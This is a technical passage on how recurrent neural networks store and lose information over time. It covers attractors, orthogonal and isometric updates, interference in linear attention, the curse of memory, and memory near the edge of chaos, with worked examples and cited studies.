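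A network that starts with only one attractor must acquire others before it can use them to store information. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, found that most standard networks start this way and that their error on long-memory tasks began to fall only when the number of attractors rose. They then trained networks to have many attractors before training them on the task. When the task was to reproduce the first number of a sequence of up to 600 steps, the mean squared error after 50 passes was below 0.001 with this preparation and above 0.5 without it. An alternative is to build the attractors into the units. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, designed a recurrent unit that can hold information by itself,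 as the tanh latch does.

### Holding a bit without correcting errors

Updates that are linear in the state, apart from an added input term, can hold bits but cannot form separate attractors. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove this for any sequence of inputs that should leave the stored symbol unchanged. Over such a sequence the update has the form s → As + b. If it returns both a and b′ to themselves, subtracting one equation from the other gives

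A(a − b′) = a − b′.

Each pass therefore preserves the size of an error in the direction that separates the two symbols. In a trained model, each pass also adds a small error. If these errors all point toward the wrong symbol and each equals a thousandth of the distance between the two symbols, the state is halfway there after 500 passes.

Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. They reported the longest length at which accuracy was at least 90%. The three tasks were to track whether a count was odd or even, a count modulo 6, and the order of three objects as they were repeatedly rearranged. A tanh network, whose nonlinearity lets it correct errors, reached 1,000 steps on all three. Gated DeltaNet, a modern layer that is linear in its state, reached 1,000 on the odd-or-even task. On the rearrangement task, its two-layer version reached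 200, and its one-layer version did not learn the training lengths.

A network can sometimes retain information over a long but finite wait without correcting errors. One of the linear models, with two layers and a gate controlled only by the input, also reached 1,000 steps on the rearrangement task. Chung and colleagues tested how the models handled errors by adding noise to the state at step 20 and comparing the run with an undisturbed one. The tanh network removed the error, but in the input-gated network it grew. In Mamba all differences decayed, which would also erase the differences between stored symbols.

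### Discrete symbols and continuous values

The tanh latch retains the sign of its starting state but not the magnitude. With no input, starting states of 0.3 and 0.7 both reach about 0.96 after five steps. To store any value in a range, a network needs a continuum of fixed points. The update s_t = s_(t−1) has one, but if the weight on s_(t−1) is 0.99 instead of 1, every value decays to zero.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) show in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* that the damage can be gradual. When a continuum of fixed points strongly attracts nearby states, a small change to the update usually destroys the individual fixed points but leaves a nearby curve or surface along which the state drifts slowly. The average error after time t is at most t times the greatest drift speed, so a value can remain accurate for as long as a task requires.

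Over longer times, the outcome depends on where the drift leads. In recurrent networks trained to remember an angle, the most common solution was a ring of stable points separated by saddles. The remembered angle drifts to a neighbouring stable point, and the final error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of stable points. With 12 evenly spaced points, for example, an angle can end up 15 degrees off, and the network retains only log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits. Two networks can be equally accurate over the training duration of 256 steps but differ greatly later because they have different numbers of stable points.

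An architecture can make slow drift easier to learn. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a network to hold an angle through a delay, using a second group of units to divide the activity of the first. Most of the network's fixed points were nearly neutral, with little pull in either direction along the ring. LSTMs and GRUs trained on the same task did not converge, perhaps because they tend to form discrete attractors.

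The original LSTM fixed the required recurrent weight at 1, so training could not change it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the network on adding two marked real numbers from a long sequence, which requires storing precise values. They started training with the input gates nearly closed to keep the stored values from drifting. On sequences of at least 1,000 steps, the network needed 853,000 training sequences on average. It then typically got one of 2,560 test sequences wrong, counting any answer off by 0.04 or more as an error.

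## What does an isometric update preserve, and what does it cost?

The LSTM's fixed weight of 1 keeps a single number in place. An orthogonal matrix can do the same for a whole vector. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, as it is for rotations, reflections and reorderings of the components. Consider the update

s_t = Q s_(t−1) + B x_t,

where the matrix B feeds in the input. Two runs that read the same input add the same B x_t, so if their old states differ by δ, their new states differ by Qδ. The length of this difference is unchanged, because

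‖Qδ‖² = δᵀQᵀQδ = δᵀδ = ‖δ‖².

The trace of an early input therefore has the same length after a million updates as after one. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by Qᵀ at each step, which also preserves length, so the gradient that reaches an early state neither vanishes nor explodes.

For any fixed input, an isometric update must be linear in the state, apart from an added term. This is because an isometry sends midpoints to midpoints, by the same argument that rules out separate attractors when L = 1, and therefore sends straight lines to straight lines. Chung and colleagues proved that such updates can hold a bit but cannot correct an error in it. The matrix Q may still depend on the input, so an update that flips the sign of its state whenever it reads a 1 is isometric. This update tracks whether the number of 1s is odd, which no contractive update can do indefinitely.

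An isometric update preserves differences between states, but two different input histories can still lead to the same state. Let Q move each number in a four-number state one place along a ring, and let each input be added to the first place. After four inputs the state is (x_4, x_3, x_2, x_1). At the next step x_1 returns to the first place, and the state becomes (x_5 + x_1, x_4, x_3, x_2). Raising x_1 by 1 still changes the state by exactly 1, but raising x_5 by 1 instead produces the same state, so any output function gives the same result for both changes.

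### Orthogonal and unitary networks on the copying task

In 2016 Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio introduced a recurrent network with a unitary matrix, the complex-number counterpart of an orthogonal matrix. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) explains that they built the matrix from structured factors, each unitary by construction, so multiplying by it takes on the order of n log n operations for n units. The network's nonlinearity, modReLU, adds a learned constant to the magnitude of each complex number and leaves its angle unchanged, so the whole update is isometric only when that constant is zero.

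The usual test for these networks is the copying task. The network reads ten random symbols followed by a long run of blanks, and must then reproduce the symbols in order. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) reviews early results in which the 2016 network kept stable gradients over hundreds of steps, where LSTMs degraded. Its structured factors could represent only some unitary matrices, and a later network without this restriction had lower error at lengths up to 2,000.

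*Hybrid Quantum-Classical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the comparison with a wait of 200 steps. The orthogonal network scoRNN was nearly perfect, while an LSTM with 168,000 parameters reached an accuracy of 97%. That accuracy probably overstates how much the LSTM remembered. If accuracy covers all 220 positions, most of which are blank, a network that outputs blanks and guesses the ten symbols would score about 96%. The LSTM's loss was 0.07, compared with about 0.095 for guessing, so it recovered only about a quarter of the information in the symbols.

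Vorontsov and colleagues reported in 2017 that hard orthogonality constraints could slow training and worsen final performance, compared with letting the singular values differ somewhat from 1. A network described as orthogonal may also have singular values that differ from 1. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) trained tanh networks to replay eight symbols of eight bits each, and a 72-unit network of the "dense orthogonal" type reached an accuracy of 1.00. Its trained weights had nonnormal parts, which an exactly orthogonal matrix cannot have, so "orthogonal" probably describes how the weights were initialized.

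The newest comparison, *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dobson and Ragni, 2026), is much less favourable. Its orthogonal network had eight units for every time step in the sequence. With a wait of 100 steps, the network came close to solving the copying task during training, then fell back to the level of guessing. With a wait of 250 steps, it never did better than guessing. Other orthogonal networks have managed longer waits, so these failures do not establish a limit on what an orthogonal matrix can store. This network also applied the ELU nonlinearity, whose slope falls towards zero as its input becomes more negative, so the full update was not isometric.

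### Saturation makes the update contractive

Suppose the network applies tanh to each component after multiplying by Q. For a unit with output y, the slope of tanh is 1 − y², which equals 1 only when y = 0. The table assumes every unit stays at the same magnitude, so the Jacobian is this slope times Q.

| Magnitude of each unit | Stretch per step | Stretch over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
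| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.00008 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 × 10^−13 |

Without further inputs, the state shrinks towards zero and traces of early inputs fade more and more slowly, as in s_t = tanh(s_(t−1)). Steady inputs keep pushing the units away from zero, and those traces can then fade exponentially even though L = 1. Scaling the inputs down keeps the units small, but any noise in the state is then larger relative to the inputs.

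Some designers require isometry only at the start of training. A network has dynamical isometry when all the singular values of its Jacobian are close to 1. A tanh network with an orthogonal weight matrix has this property near the zero state, and training can then change the weights as needed. Scaling the weight matrix so that its largest eigenvalue is about 1 in absolute value is a weaker condition. A large matrix of independent Gaussian weights scaled this way has singular values spread between roughly 0 and 2, so a single step can double some differences and almost erase others.

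In *Understanding Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion*, Qin and Sharpee treat memory as the preservation of distances between the network's responses to different inputs. They derive an initialisation for networks of several interacting populations that sets the leading eigenvalue to 1 and aligns the connections so that information passes between populations. They report faster training and better sequential memory on the copying task and on handwritten digits read as a sequence.

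### Inputs that never fade interfere

Linear attention shows the effect of accumulation most simply. It replaces the Transformer's growing list of past entries with one matrix S of fixed size. For each item, the model computes a key vector k and a value vector v, and adds their outer product to the state:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ.

Two runs that read the same item add the same product, so the difference between their states does not change. This is the isometric update with Q equal to the identity matrix. To look up a key q, the model computes Sᵀq, the sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by the inner product of its key with q.

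Take keys of two numbers and values of one. Storing 5 under (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1) gives the state (5, 7), and each key retrieves its own value exactly. Now store 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8). The state becomes (11, 15), and the lookups return these results:

| Key | Stored value | Retrieved value | Cross-talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 18.6 | 8.6 |

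None of the stored values has faded. The first lookup still includes the full 5, but it also includes 6 from the third pair. Storing only two pairs, with values 11 and 15, would produce the same state, (11, 15), so no method of reading the state could recover all three values without further knowledge about them.

Retrieval without cross-talk requires orthogonal keys, and a d-dimensional space can hold at most d of them. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) points out that a linear Transformer may therefore be over capacity as soon as the sequence is longer than the dimension of its keys. The paper's remedy, the delta rule, subtracts the value already stored under a key before writing a new one, so the update is no longer an exact isometry.

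A clever choice of keys cannot avoid the problem. *TANSAR* (2026) includes a lower bound on the cross-talk for n keys of length 1 in d dimensions. Arrange all the inner products between keys in an n-by-n matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues equal n/d each, and is therefore at least n²/d. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by n leaves an average squared cross-talk per key of at least

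n/d − 1,

if the values are uncorrelated and have length 1. With twice as many keys as dimensions, the interference is on average at least as strong as the signal.

Keys that are merely random do worse. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) find a noise-to-signal ratio of about n/d for independent Gaussian keys and values, so some cross-talk occurs even when n is well below d.

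A model can tolerate a lot of cross-talk if it only has to identify the right value in a known list. For this task, *TANSAR* puts the capacity for random keys at around d²/(2 log M), where M is the number of possible values. This gives about 250,000 pairs for d = 2,048 and a few thousand values. The estimate assumes independent keys. If all the keys share a component, interference along it grows in proportion to the number of pairs. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies the best possible matrix for storing p associations, which need not be a plain sum of outer products. The relevant load is p log p/d², so the number of associations can again grow almost as fast as d².

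### How many past inputs can a linear network recall?

In 2004 White, Lee and Sompolinsky, in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, asked how far back one can recover a linear network's inputs from its current state. The network has N units and receives one random number per step. For each lag k, a separate linear output reconstructs the input from k steps ago as accurately as possible. The memory function m(k) is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and 0 when the output recovers nothing of that input.

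For a stable network without noise, these scores add up to exactly N over all lags. The matrix Q determines how that total is divided among the lags. For the ring above, with N places and T inputs, each place holds the sum of T/N inputs, so the best reconstruction of any one input has m(k) = N/T. Almost any other orthogonal matrix gives the same share in the long run. After 40,000 inputs, a network with 400 units retains 1% of each input, including the newest.

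White and colleagues therefore got better recall from a network that forgets slightly. They multiplied a random orthogonal matrix by a factor just below 1 and added a little noise at every step. With 400 units and a noise variance of 0.0001, the network's recall reached furthest back when L was about 0.99. At that value, their approximate formula gives an m(k) of at least one half for inputs up to about 220 steps back. With L closer to 1, interference from the distant past degraded recall of even recent inputs. For the reach to grow in proportion to N, both 1 − L and the noise variance must shrink in proportion to 1/N.

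A network that erases its oldest entry does better still. Cutting the ring between the last place and the first makes each number leave the state after N steps. The resulting shift register has L = 1 but is not isometric, because it deletes one direction of the state at every step. Without noise, it recalls the last N inputs perfectly and nothing earlier. Unlike the random orthogonal network's, its reach is longest as L approaches 1, because old inputs never re-enter the state.

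Dobson and Ragni used this design for the network that solved their copying task at both lengths. They had measured the number of independent directions in the state that past inputs affect with comparable strength. In a 200-unit orthogonal network, this number levelled off well below 200 within 100 steps, although the size of each input's effect stayed well-behaved. Their shift network avoids overlap between inputs by giving each time step its own eight units. The state therefore grows with the sequence, so the result shows that keeping inputs apart helps, but not how to do it in a state of fixed size.

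The limit of N applies to inputs with no structure. *Short Term Memory in Networks via the Restricted Isometry Property* (Charles, Yap and Rozell, 2013) proves that a randomly connected linear network can recover input sequences much longer than its number of units if the inputs are sparse, meaning they have few nonzero components in a known basis. A decoder can then separate inputs that overlap in the state, because few combinations of them are plausible.

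### Noise is preserved as well

An isometric update preserves noise as well as it preserves inputs. Suppose each step adds independent noise of variance 1 to every unit. Rotation does not change the spread of this noise, so after n steps it has variance n in every direction. An input that first changed the state by a vector of length 1 still changes it by a vector of length 1, so its signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length divided by the variance, is 1/n. The ratio is the same for the newest input and the oldest, and the n ratios add up to 1.

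Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, call this total the memory capacity and prove that it is exactly 1 for any stable network whose matrix is normal, meaning that it commutes with its transpose. The capacity of any network of N units is at most N, or √N if the units saturate. Lee (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, extends the result for normal matrices to any finite number of steps, and so to exact isometry, where the noise never settles to a steady level.

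A network with a capacity of 1 may still recall more than one input, because this total measures the signal-to-noise ratio relative to the noise added in one step. If that noise has variance 0.000001, each input still has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000 after 1,000 steps. The measure also treats all the other inputs as known, so it leaves out the interference that limits White and colleagues' network.

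The shift register again does better than the ring, because it discards noise along with old inputs. Its newest entry has accumulated one step of noise, the next two, and the last N, so the total is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or about 6.6 for 400 units. Ganguli gives this growth, of order log N, in lecture slides.

Lee notes that if no further noise or input arrives, any known, invertible linear update preserves information exactly, whether or not it is isometric. Even a contractive update does so, because it shrinks the signal and the noise already in the state together. Whether a model can still use the information depends on its output function. In Lee's tests, a decoder fitted at one time fell to chance at later times because the state had moved, although the information was unchanged. Correcting the decoder for the known motion restored its decisions. Similarly, an output layer can read a rotating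 memory only if it accounts for how far the state has turned.

### Nothing can be discarded

An isometric update cannot remove what the model has read, even though much of it soon stops mattering. Anyone who knows the input x_t can undo the update, since s_(t−1) = Qᵀ(s_t − B x_t). In *Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks*, MacKay, Vicol and colleagues (2018) wanted this property to save memory. Backpropagation through time normally stores every intermediate state, but a reversible network can recompute them instead. They split the state into two halves and update each half using the other. In the version that never forgets, the network only adds to each half, so subtracting the same amounts recovers the previous state. This update is reversible without being isometric, but the difficulty they found, that the network cannot discard information it no longer needs, applies to isometric updates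 too.

Suppose a network must repeat each symbol one step after reading it. An ordinary network needs only a few units for this, because it can overwrite each symbol with the next. A reversible network that solves the task must hold the whole sequence in its final state, s_T. This is because s_T determines the last symbol, x_T, and the two together are enough to undo the last update and recover s_(T−1). That state determines x_(T−1), and so on back to the beginning. Eight units of 32 bits each hold 256 bits, and each symbol takes three bits if there are eight possible symbols, so a reversible network of this size can solve the task for at most 85 symbols.

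The trained networks fell short of that limit. On 50-symbol sequences, the non-forgetting network correctly repeated an average of 18.6 symbols with eight units, 27.3 with 16 and 47.9 with 32, compared with about six expected from guessing.

MacKay and colleagues also measured how much forgetting a network needs. Suppose that a unit stores one of M equally spaced values and the update multiplies it by a factor f below 1. The results occupy only a fraction f of the original range, so about fM of the values remain distinguishable at the same spacing. The unit has lost

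log₂ M − log₂(fM) = log₂(1/f)

bits. Halving a number costs one bit, multiplying it by 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and f = 1 costs nothing. In exact arithmetic one could undo all of these multiplications, so the loss comes from the fixed spacing of the stored values.

In their 2018 experiments, MacKay and colleagues saved the lost bits outside the state, which kept the network reversible while allowing it to forget. They could then cap the number of bits each unit lost per step. The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) of a one-layer reversible GRU on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text.

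| Most bits a unit can lose per step | Smallest factor f | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 82.2 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 81.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 81.5 |

Limiting each unit to forgetting two bits per step did little harm, but a one-bit limit hurt performance, even though it still lets a unit halve its content at every step and so retain only about a thousandth of it after ten. The network apparently benefits from clearing a unit almost at once. Without any forgetting, the best reversible GRU lowered its training perplexity only to 110, whereas heavily regularised ordinary networks can reach 50. The norm of its state grew very quickly, and penalties, normalisation and better initialisation did not solve the problem.

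This kind of growth also affects isometric updates. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, the state's squared length increases by the same average amount at each step. After 10,000 steps, the state is about 100 times as long as a single input's contribution. A layer that rescales the state to a fixed length before reading it will therefore shrink every input's contribution, even though the update preserves its length.

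### Small changes to the weights have large effects

Requiring Q to be orthogonal preserves the lengths of vectors but doesn't fix the angles by which Q rotates them. Because the same update applies at every step, a small error in its weights affects an early input repeatedly. If training changes a rotation angle by 0.001 radians, an input from 1,000 steps ago ends up one radian (57 degrees) from where the output layer was trained to read it.

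Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call this the curse of memory, and calculate it for the scalar update s_t = a s_(t−1) + x_t. Let the inputs be white noise with variance 1 and let a lie between 0 and 1. Differentiating the unrolled sum x_t + a x_(t−1) + a² x_(t−2) + … with respect to a gives

ds_t/da = x_(t−1) + 2a x_(t−2) + 3a² x_(t−3) + …

An input from j steps ago has the coefficient j a^(j−1). The factor j appears because the input has passed through j multiplications by a, and changing a alters all of them. The inputs are independent, so the variance is the sum of the squared coefficients:

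Var(ds_t/da) = Σ j² a^(2j−2) = (1 + a²)/(1 − a²)³.

The variance of the state itself is only 1/(1 − a²).

| a | Standard deviation of the state | Standard deviation of ds/da | Variance of ds/da |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 16 | 264 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 501 | about 250,000 |
| 0.999 | 22 | 15,800 | about 250 million |

Making 1 − a ten times smaller makes the variance about a thousand times larger, even though gradients don't explode through the chain of states, since every Jacobian is below 1. At a = 1 the sum grows without limit and is about T³/3 after T steps. The variance is larger still when neighbouring inputs are similar. If the input never changes within a sequence, the variance at a = 0.99 is 100 million, because the effects of successive inputs all add in the same direction.

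Whether a change in a is small also depends on the value of a. At a = 0.999, a change of 0.0001 shifts the state by about 7% of its standard deviation but changes 1 − a, which sets the length of the memory, by 10%. Zucchet and Orvieto therefore recommend training a parameter ν instead of a, where a = exp(−exp(ν)), so that equal steps in ν change 1 − a by roughly equal percentages. They also multiply the inputs by √(1 − a²) to keep the state's size constant. If one holds this scaling fixed while differentiating, the standard deviation of ds/dν is about 0.7 at both a = 0.99 and a = 0.999.

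These remedies work close to isometry but fail at exact isometry (a = 1), where the scaling would multiply every input by zero and ν would have to be minus infinity. They also do little to reduce sensitivity to the angles of complex weights. Zucchet and Orvieto find that this sensitivity still grows without limit as the magnitude approaches 1, and that adjusting the angle's parameter to compensate makes learning harder.

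In 2024 they trained networks to imitate a random linear network with ten units, whose decay rates they could move towards 1. A linear network with a full weight matrix did worse as the memory lengthened. A linear recurrent unit (LRU), which has a diagonal matrix and both remedies, did much better with a tenth of the parameters. Most of the improvement came from the matrix structure, since restricting the full matrix to small blocks along the diagonal closed most of the gap, even though it reduced what the network could represent. With this structure, each sensitive direction involves only a few weights, and Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight, can take small steps for those and larger ones for the rest. In a full matrix the sensitivity is spread over all the weights, so Adam has to take small steps for all of them.

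## What happens to early inputs when the update expands?

An isometric update keeps the trace of an early input at its original size while noise accumulates. An expansive update can enlarge the trace. If the state can grow without limit, this expansion can keep the first input readable indefinitely. If the state is bounded, as in a tanh network, the growth has to stop, and the way it stops can destroy the trace.

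### Expansion in an unbounded state

Take the scalar update with noise,

s_t = L s_(t−1) + x_t + n_t,

where the n_t are independent with mean zero and variance v. The state starts at zero, the first input x_0 equals 1, and for now all later inputs are zero. Unrolling the update gives

s_T = L^T (1 + n_0) + L^(T−1) n_1 + … + L n_(T−1) + n_T.

The signal is L^T. The noise terms are independent, so their variances add up, and the signal-to-noise ratio of the first input is

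L^(2T) / (v (1 + L² + … + L^(2T))).

For L below 1 the sum in the denominator stays between 1 and 1/(1 − L²), so the ratio decays like L^(2T). For L = 1 the sum is T + 1 and the ratio is 1/(v(T + 1)). For L above 1, dividing the numerator and denominator by L^(2T) turns the sum into 1 + L^(−2) + … + L^(−2T), which converges, and the ratio tends to

(1 − 1/L²) / v.

With v = 0.01 the ratio is 100 when the input arrives, and then changes as follows:

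| Steps T | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 75 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^−8 | 0.99 | 17.4 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^−91 | 0.10 | 17.4 | 75 |

Expansion helps retain early inputs because noise that arrives later is multiplied fewer times than the signal. It does not help against n_0, the noise that arrives with the input and grows with it.

Lee shows that under a normal matrix, for a component that the update multiplies by μ at each step, the input from k steps ago has a share |μ|^(2k) / Σ_j |μ|^(2j) of the total signal-to-noise ratio. The shares add up to one for any |μ|, so expansion only shifts them from the newest inputs to the oldest. With |μ| = L = 1.1 and T = 100, the first input has about 17% of the total and the newest about a billionth. A model that expanded in every direction would therefore retain the beginning of a text but very little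 of the most recent word.

The state also grows without limit. At L = 1.1, the first input's contribution overflows 32-bit arithmetic after about 930 steps.

Later inputs interfere as well. If they are independent with variance q, they add to the noise from step 1 onwards, and the limiting ratio drops to

1 / (v + (v + q)/(L² − 1)).

Even without noise, q = 1 gives a ratio of only 0.21 at L = 1.1, because the combined contribution of the later inputs has almost five times the variance of the first input's contribution. At L = 2, the ratio is 3.

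If the possible inputs are few and far enough apart, a decoder can separate them exactly. Let s_t = 2 s_(t−1) + x_t, with inputs of 0 or 1 and no noise. The inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 produce the states 1, 2, 5 and 11, and 11 is 1011 in binary. Each step adds the new input as the last binary digit, so the state records every input. This update keeps every digit large enough to read, whereas the contractive update s_t = 0.5 s_(t−1) + 0.5 x_t shifts older inputs towards digits too small to read. However, the expanding update's state needs another digit at every step.

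### Amplifying for a limited time

A network can get some of this benefit without its state growing forever if the amplified signal eventually leaves the state. Suppose a shift register with N places multiplies each entry by g > 1 at each shift. The update is expansive, but all its eigenvalues are zero and an input is gone after N steps. Until then, by the same calculation as above, the input's signal-to-noise ratio never drops below 1 − 1/g² times what it would be with only one step's noise.

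For N = 400, the memory capacity, which is the sum of these ratios, is about 2.4 at g = 0.9 and more than 70 at g = 1.1, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary register. Ganguli shows in *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory* that as N grows, the capacity stays constant if the gain is below 1 but grows in proportion to N if it is above 1. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) describes the same transient amplification in a chain with some feedback, where the signal dies out gradually instead of abruptly at the end.

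At g = 1.1, an input still grows by an impractical factor of about 3 × 10^16 by the time it reaches the last of 400 places. Ganguli and colleagues show that a network of saturating units can reach its memory limit of about √N by spreading the signal over more and more units instead of making any one unit more active. In their example, layer k of the chain has about k units, with connections of strength about 1/k. A chain of 135 layers needs roughly 9,000 units and holds a sequence for 135 times a single unit's time constant, or 1.35 seconds if that constant is 10 milliseconds.

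### Folding in a bounded state

The components of a tanh network's state lie between −1 and 1, so the difference between two states cannot keep growing. A difference of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches 1 after 73 steps.

In the one-unit latch, growth stops once the state moves away from zero and settles at an attractor. A bounded state can therefore hold a memory permanently even if the update expands in some regions, provided the state does not stay in them.

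If differences go on expanding along the whole run, the update has to fold the state back into its range, bringing states that were far apart close together. The simplest example is the doubling map,

s → 2s mod 1,

which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the integer part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the integer part deletes the digit that crossed the point. Starting from 0.1011, or 0.6875 in decimal, the map gives

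0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1 → 0.

The map x → 2x mod 1 discards the leading bit of the state at each step, so a starting value of b bits is gone after b steps. For example, the states 0.3 and 0.8 differ by half the range, but both go to 0.6. The map jumps at 0.5 on the interval. If we treat 0 and 1 as the same point and measure distance around the resulting circle, it is continuous and has L = 2.

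If the starting value has infinitely many digits, the state after n steps still depends on it, but only through the digits from n + 1 onwards. The map deletes the large features of the starting value first and magnifies details that were once too small to see.

### Chaos and noise

A system is chaotic if its state stays bounded and small differences between nearby runs grow exponentially on average, which means its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive. For the doubling map this exponent is ln 2, or one bit per step. An L above 1 is necessary for chaos but not sufficient, since the latch has an L above 1 and is not chaotic.

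Noise quickly erases the past in a chaotic system. Suppose we add an unknown random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1/1,024, to the doubling map's state. Ten steps later, the map has multiplied that number by 1,024, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding it modulo 1 to the rest of the state spreads the state evenly too, whatever its value was before the noise. The state therefore carries no information about inputs from before the noise.

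The unbounded update avoided this loss because it stretched signal and noise by the same factor, which kept their ratio constant. Folding maps states that differ by a whole turn to the same point, so once the noise fills the range, the signal is indistinguishable from it.

How long noise takes to erase the starting point depends mainly on the dynamics. Noise of size ε fills a range of size 1 after roughly ln(1/ε)/λ steps, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. For the doubling map, making the noise a thousand times smaller adds only about ten steps. Under an isometric update that moves the state around the circle by a fixed amount, the accumulated error grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. With noise of standard deviation 0.001 per step, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.32 after 100,000 steps, so some trace of the starting point survives.

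*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) measured this kind of growth in a large network. Jones turned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a Transformer, into a recurrent map with a state of 896 numbers. At each step, the model took a single vector after a fixed prompt and predicted the next word. Its next input was the average of all the word vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This average cannot leave the region spanned by the word vectors, so the state is bounded. The loop either settled into repeating text or was chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a vector added inside the network.

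Jones then ran each loop twice, changing only how the computer grouped the requests, which alters the rounding errors. Even with 64-bit numbers, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, compared with 7 of 192 periodic ones. The chaotic runs diverged at the rate given by their Lyapunov exponents. These loops read no new text after the prompt, so the experiment shows that errors grow but does not measure how long a model remembers its inputs.

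Chaos in a large network expands only some directions. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of such networks in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* and found attractors with far fewer dimensions than the state space. Most differences between states therefore shrink, and an early input can disappear through contraction before chaos scrambles it. The low dimension might also leave some directions fairly reliable. Lajoie, Lin and colleagues (2016) raise this possibility for spiking networks in *Encoding in Balanced Networks*, where chaos can have a surprisingly simple structure even though it seems likely to obscure small changes in a stimulus.

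### Does memory peak at the onset of chaos?

Researchers have long suspected that recurrent networks work best at the "edge of chaos". The network loses information about its inputs too quickly below this edge, and its own activity obscures them above it. The usual test case is a large network with random connections of adjustable overall strength g. Without input, its activity dies out for g below 1 and is chaotic for g above 1.

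In *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2016) calculated two thresholds for a continuous-time tanh version of such a network receiving fluctuating input. Above the first, the Jacobian at a typical moment has directions in which differences grow. Above the second, the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive and the network is chaotic. Both thresholds are at g = 1 without input, but input separates them. At one input strength, chaos begins only at g = 1.48.

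Between the thresholds, some differences grow at every moment, but all shrink in the long run because the directions of growth keep changing. For example, if an update alternates between the matrices diag(2, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 2), each step doubles some differences, but any two consecutive steps halve all of them. Schuecker and colleagues suggest that input makes the network's unstable directions change faster, so no difference stays in one of them long enough to keep growing.

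To measure memory, they reconstructed a past signal from the current activity of a few units, treating the rest of the input as noise. They then subtracted the short memory each unit has by itself. The remaining memory, which is due to the connections, was greatest between the two thresholds, where it made up about half of the total. Memory for recent signals peaked near the first threshold and memory for older ones near the second. For weak input, memory fell steeply once the network became chaotic.

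Their explanation is that stronger connections pass the signal on more effectively but also increase the activity that the network generates itself. This activity adds noise to the reconstruction and pushes units towards saturation, where they respond less to the signal.

### A discrete-time test

The regime that Schuecker and colleagues found does not exist in the corresponding discrete-time network, where the two thresholds coincide. In *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos*, Haruna and Nakajima (2019) analysed that case for weak input and checked the theory against simulations of 1,000 units. Input still raises the onset of chaos from g² = 1 to about 1.39 when its variance is 0.01, because it pushes the state more often into regions where the update contracts.

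Their formulas give the values below for this input. For an output that reads one unit, network memory is the sum of the reconstruction scores at all lags except the first. The total over all lags, including the first, cannot exceed 1.

| g² | Lyapunov exponent | Score at each lag relative to the lag before | Network memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.06 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 1.1 | −0.04 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
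| 1.2 | −0.02 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 1.39 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.19 |

Memory peaks well before the network with input becomes chaotic, at a point where it would already be chaotic without input. Haruna and Nakajima found the same for mutual information and Fisher information. At g² = 2, the scores decline with lag no faster than at g² = 1.2, but the network's own activity is so large that the input accounts for very little of the state.

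The Lipschitz constant doesn't locate this peak. The largest singular value of a large random matrix of this kind is about 2g and the activation function has slope 1 at zero, so L is about 2.1 at g² = 1.1. The update is expansive at any g above about 0.5. The best memory occurs with L well above 1 and a Lyapunov exponent slightly below zero. Even there, memory is short, since a score that drops by 8% per lag falls to about 0.02% of its initial value after 100 steps.

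### How general is the peak?

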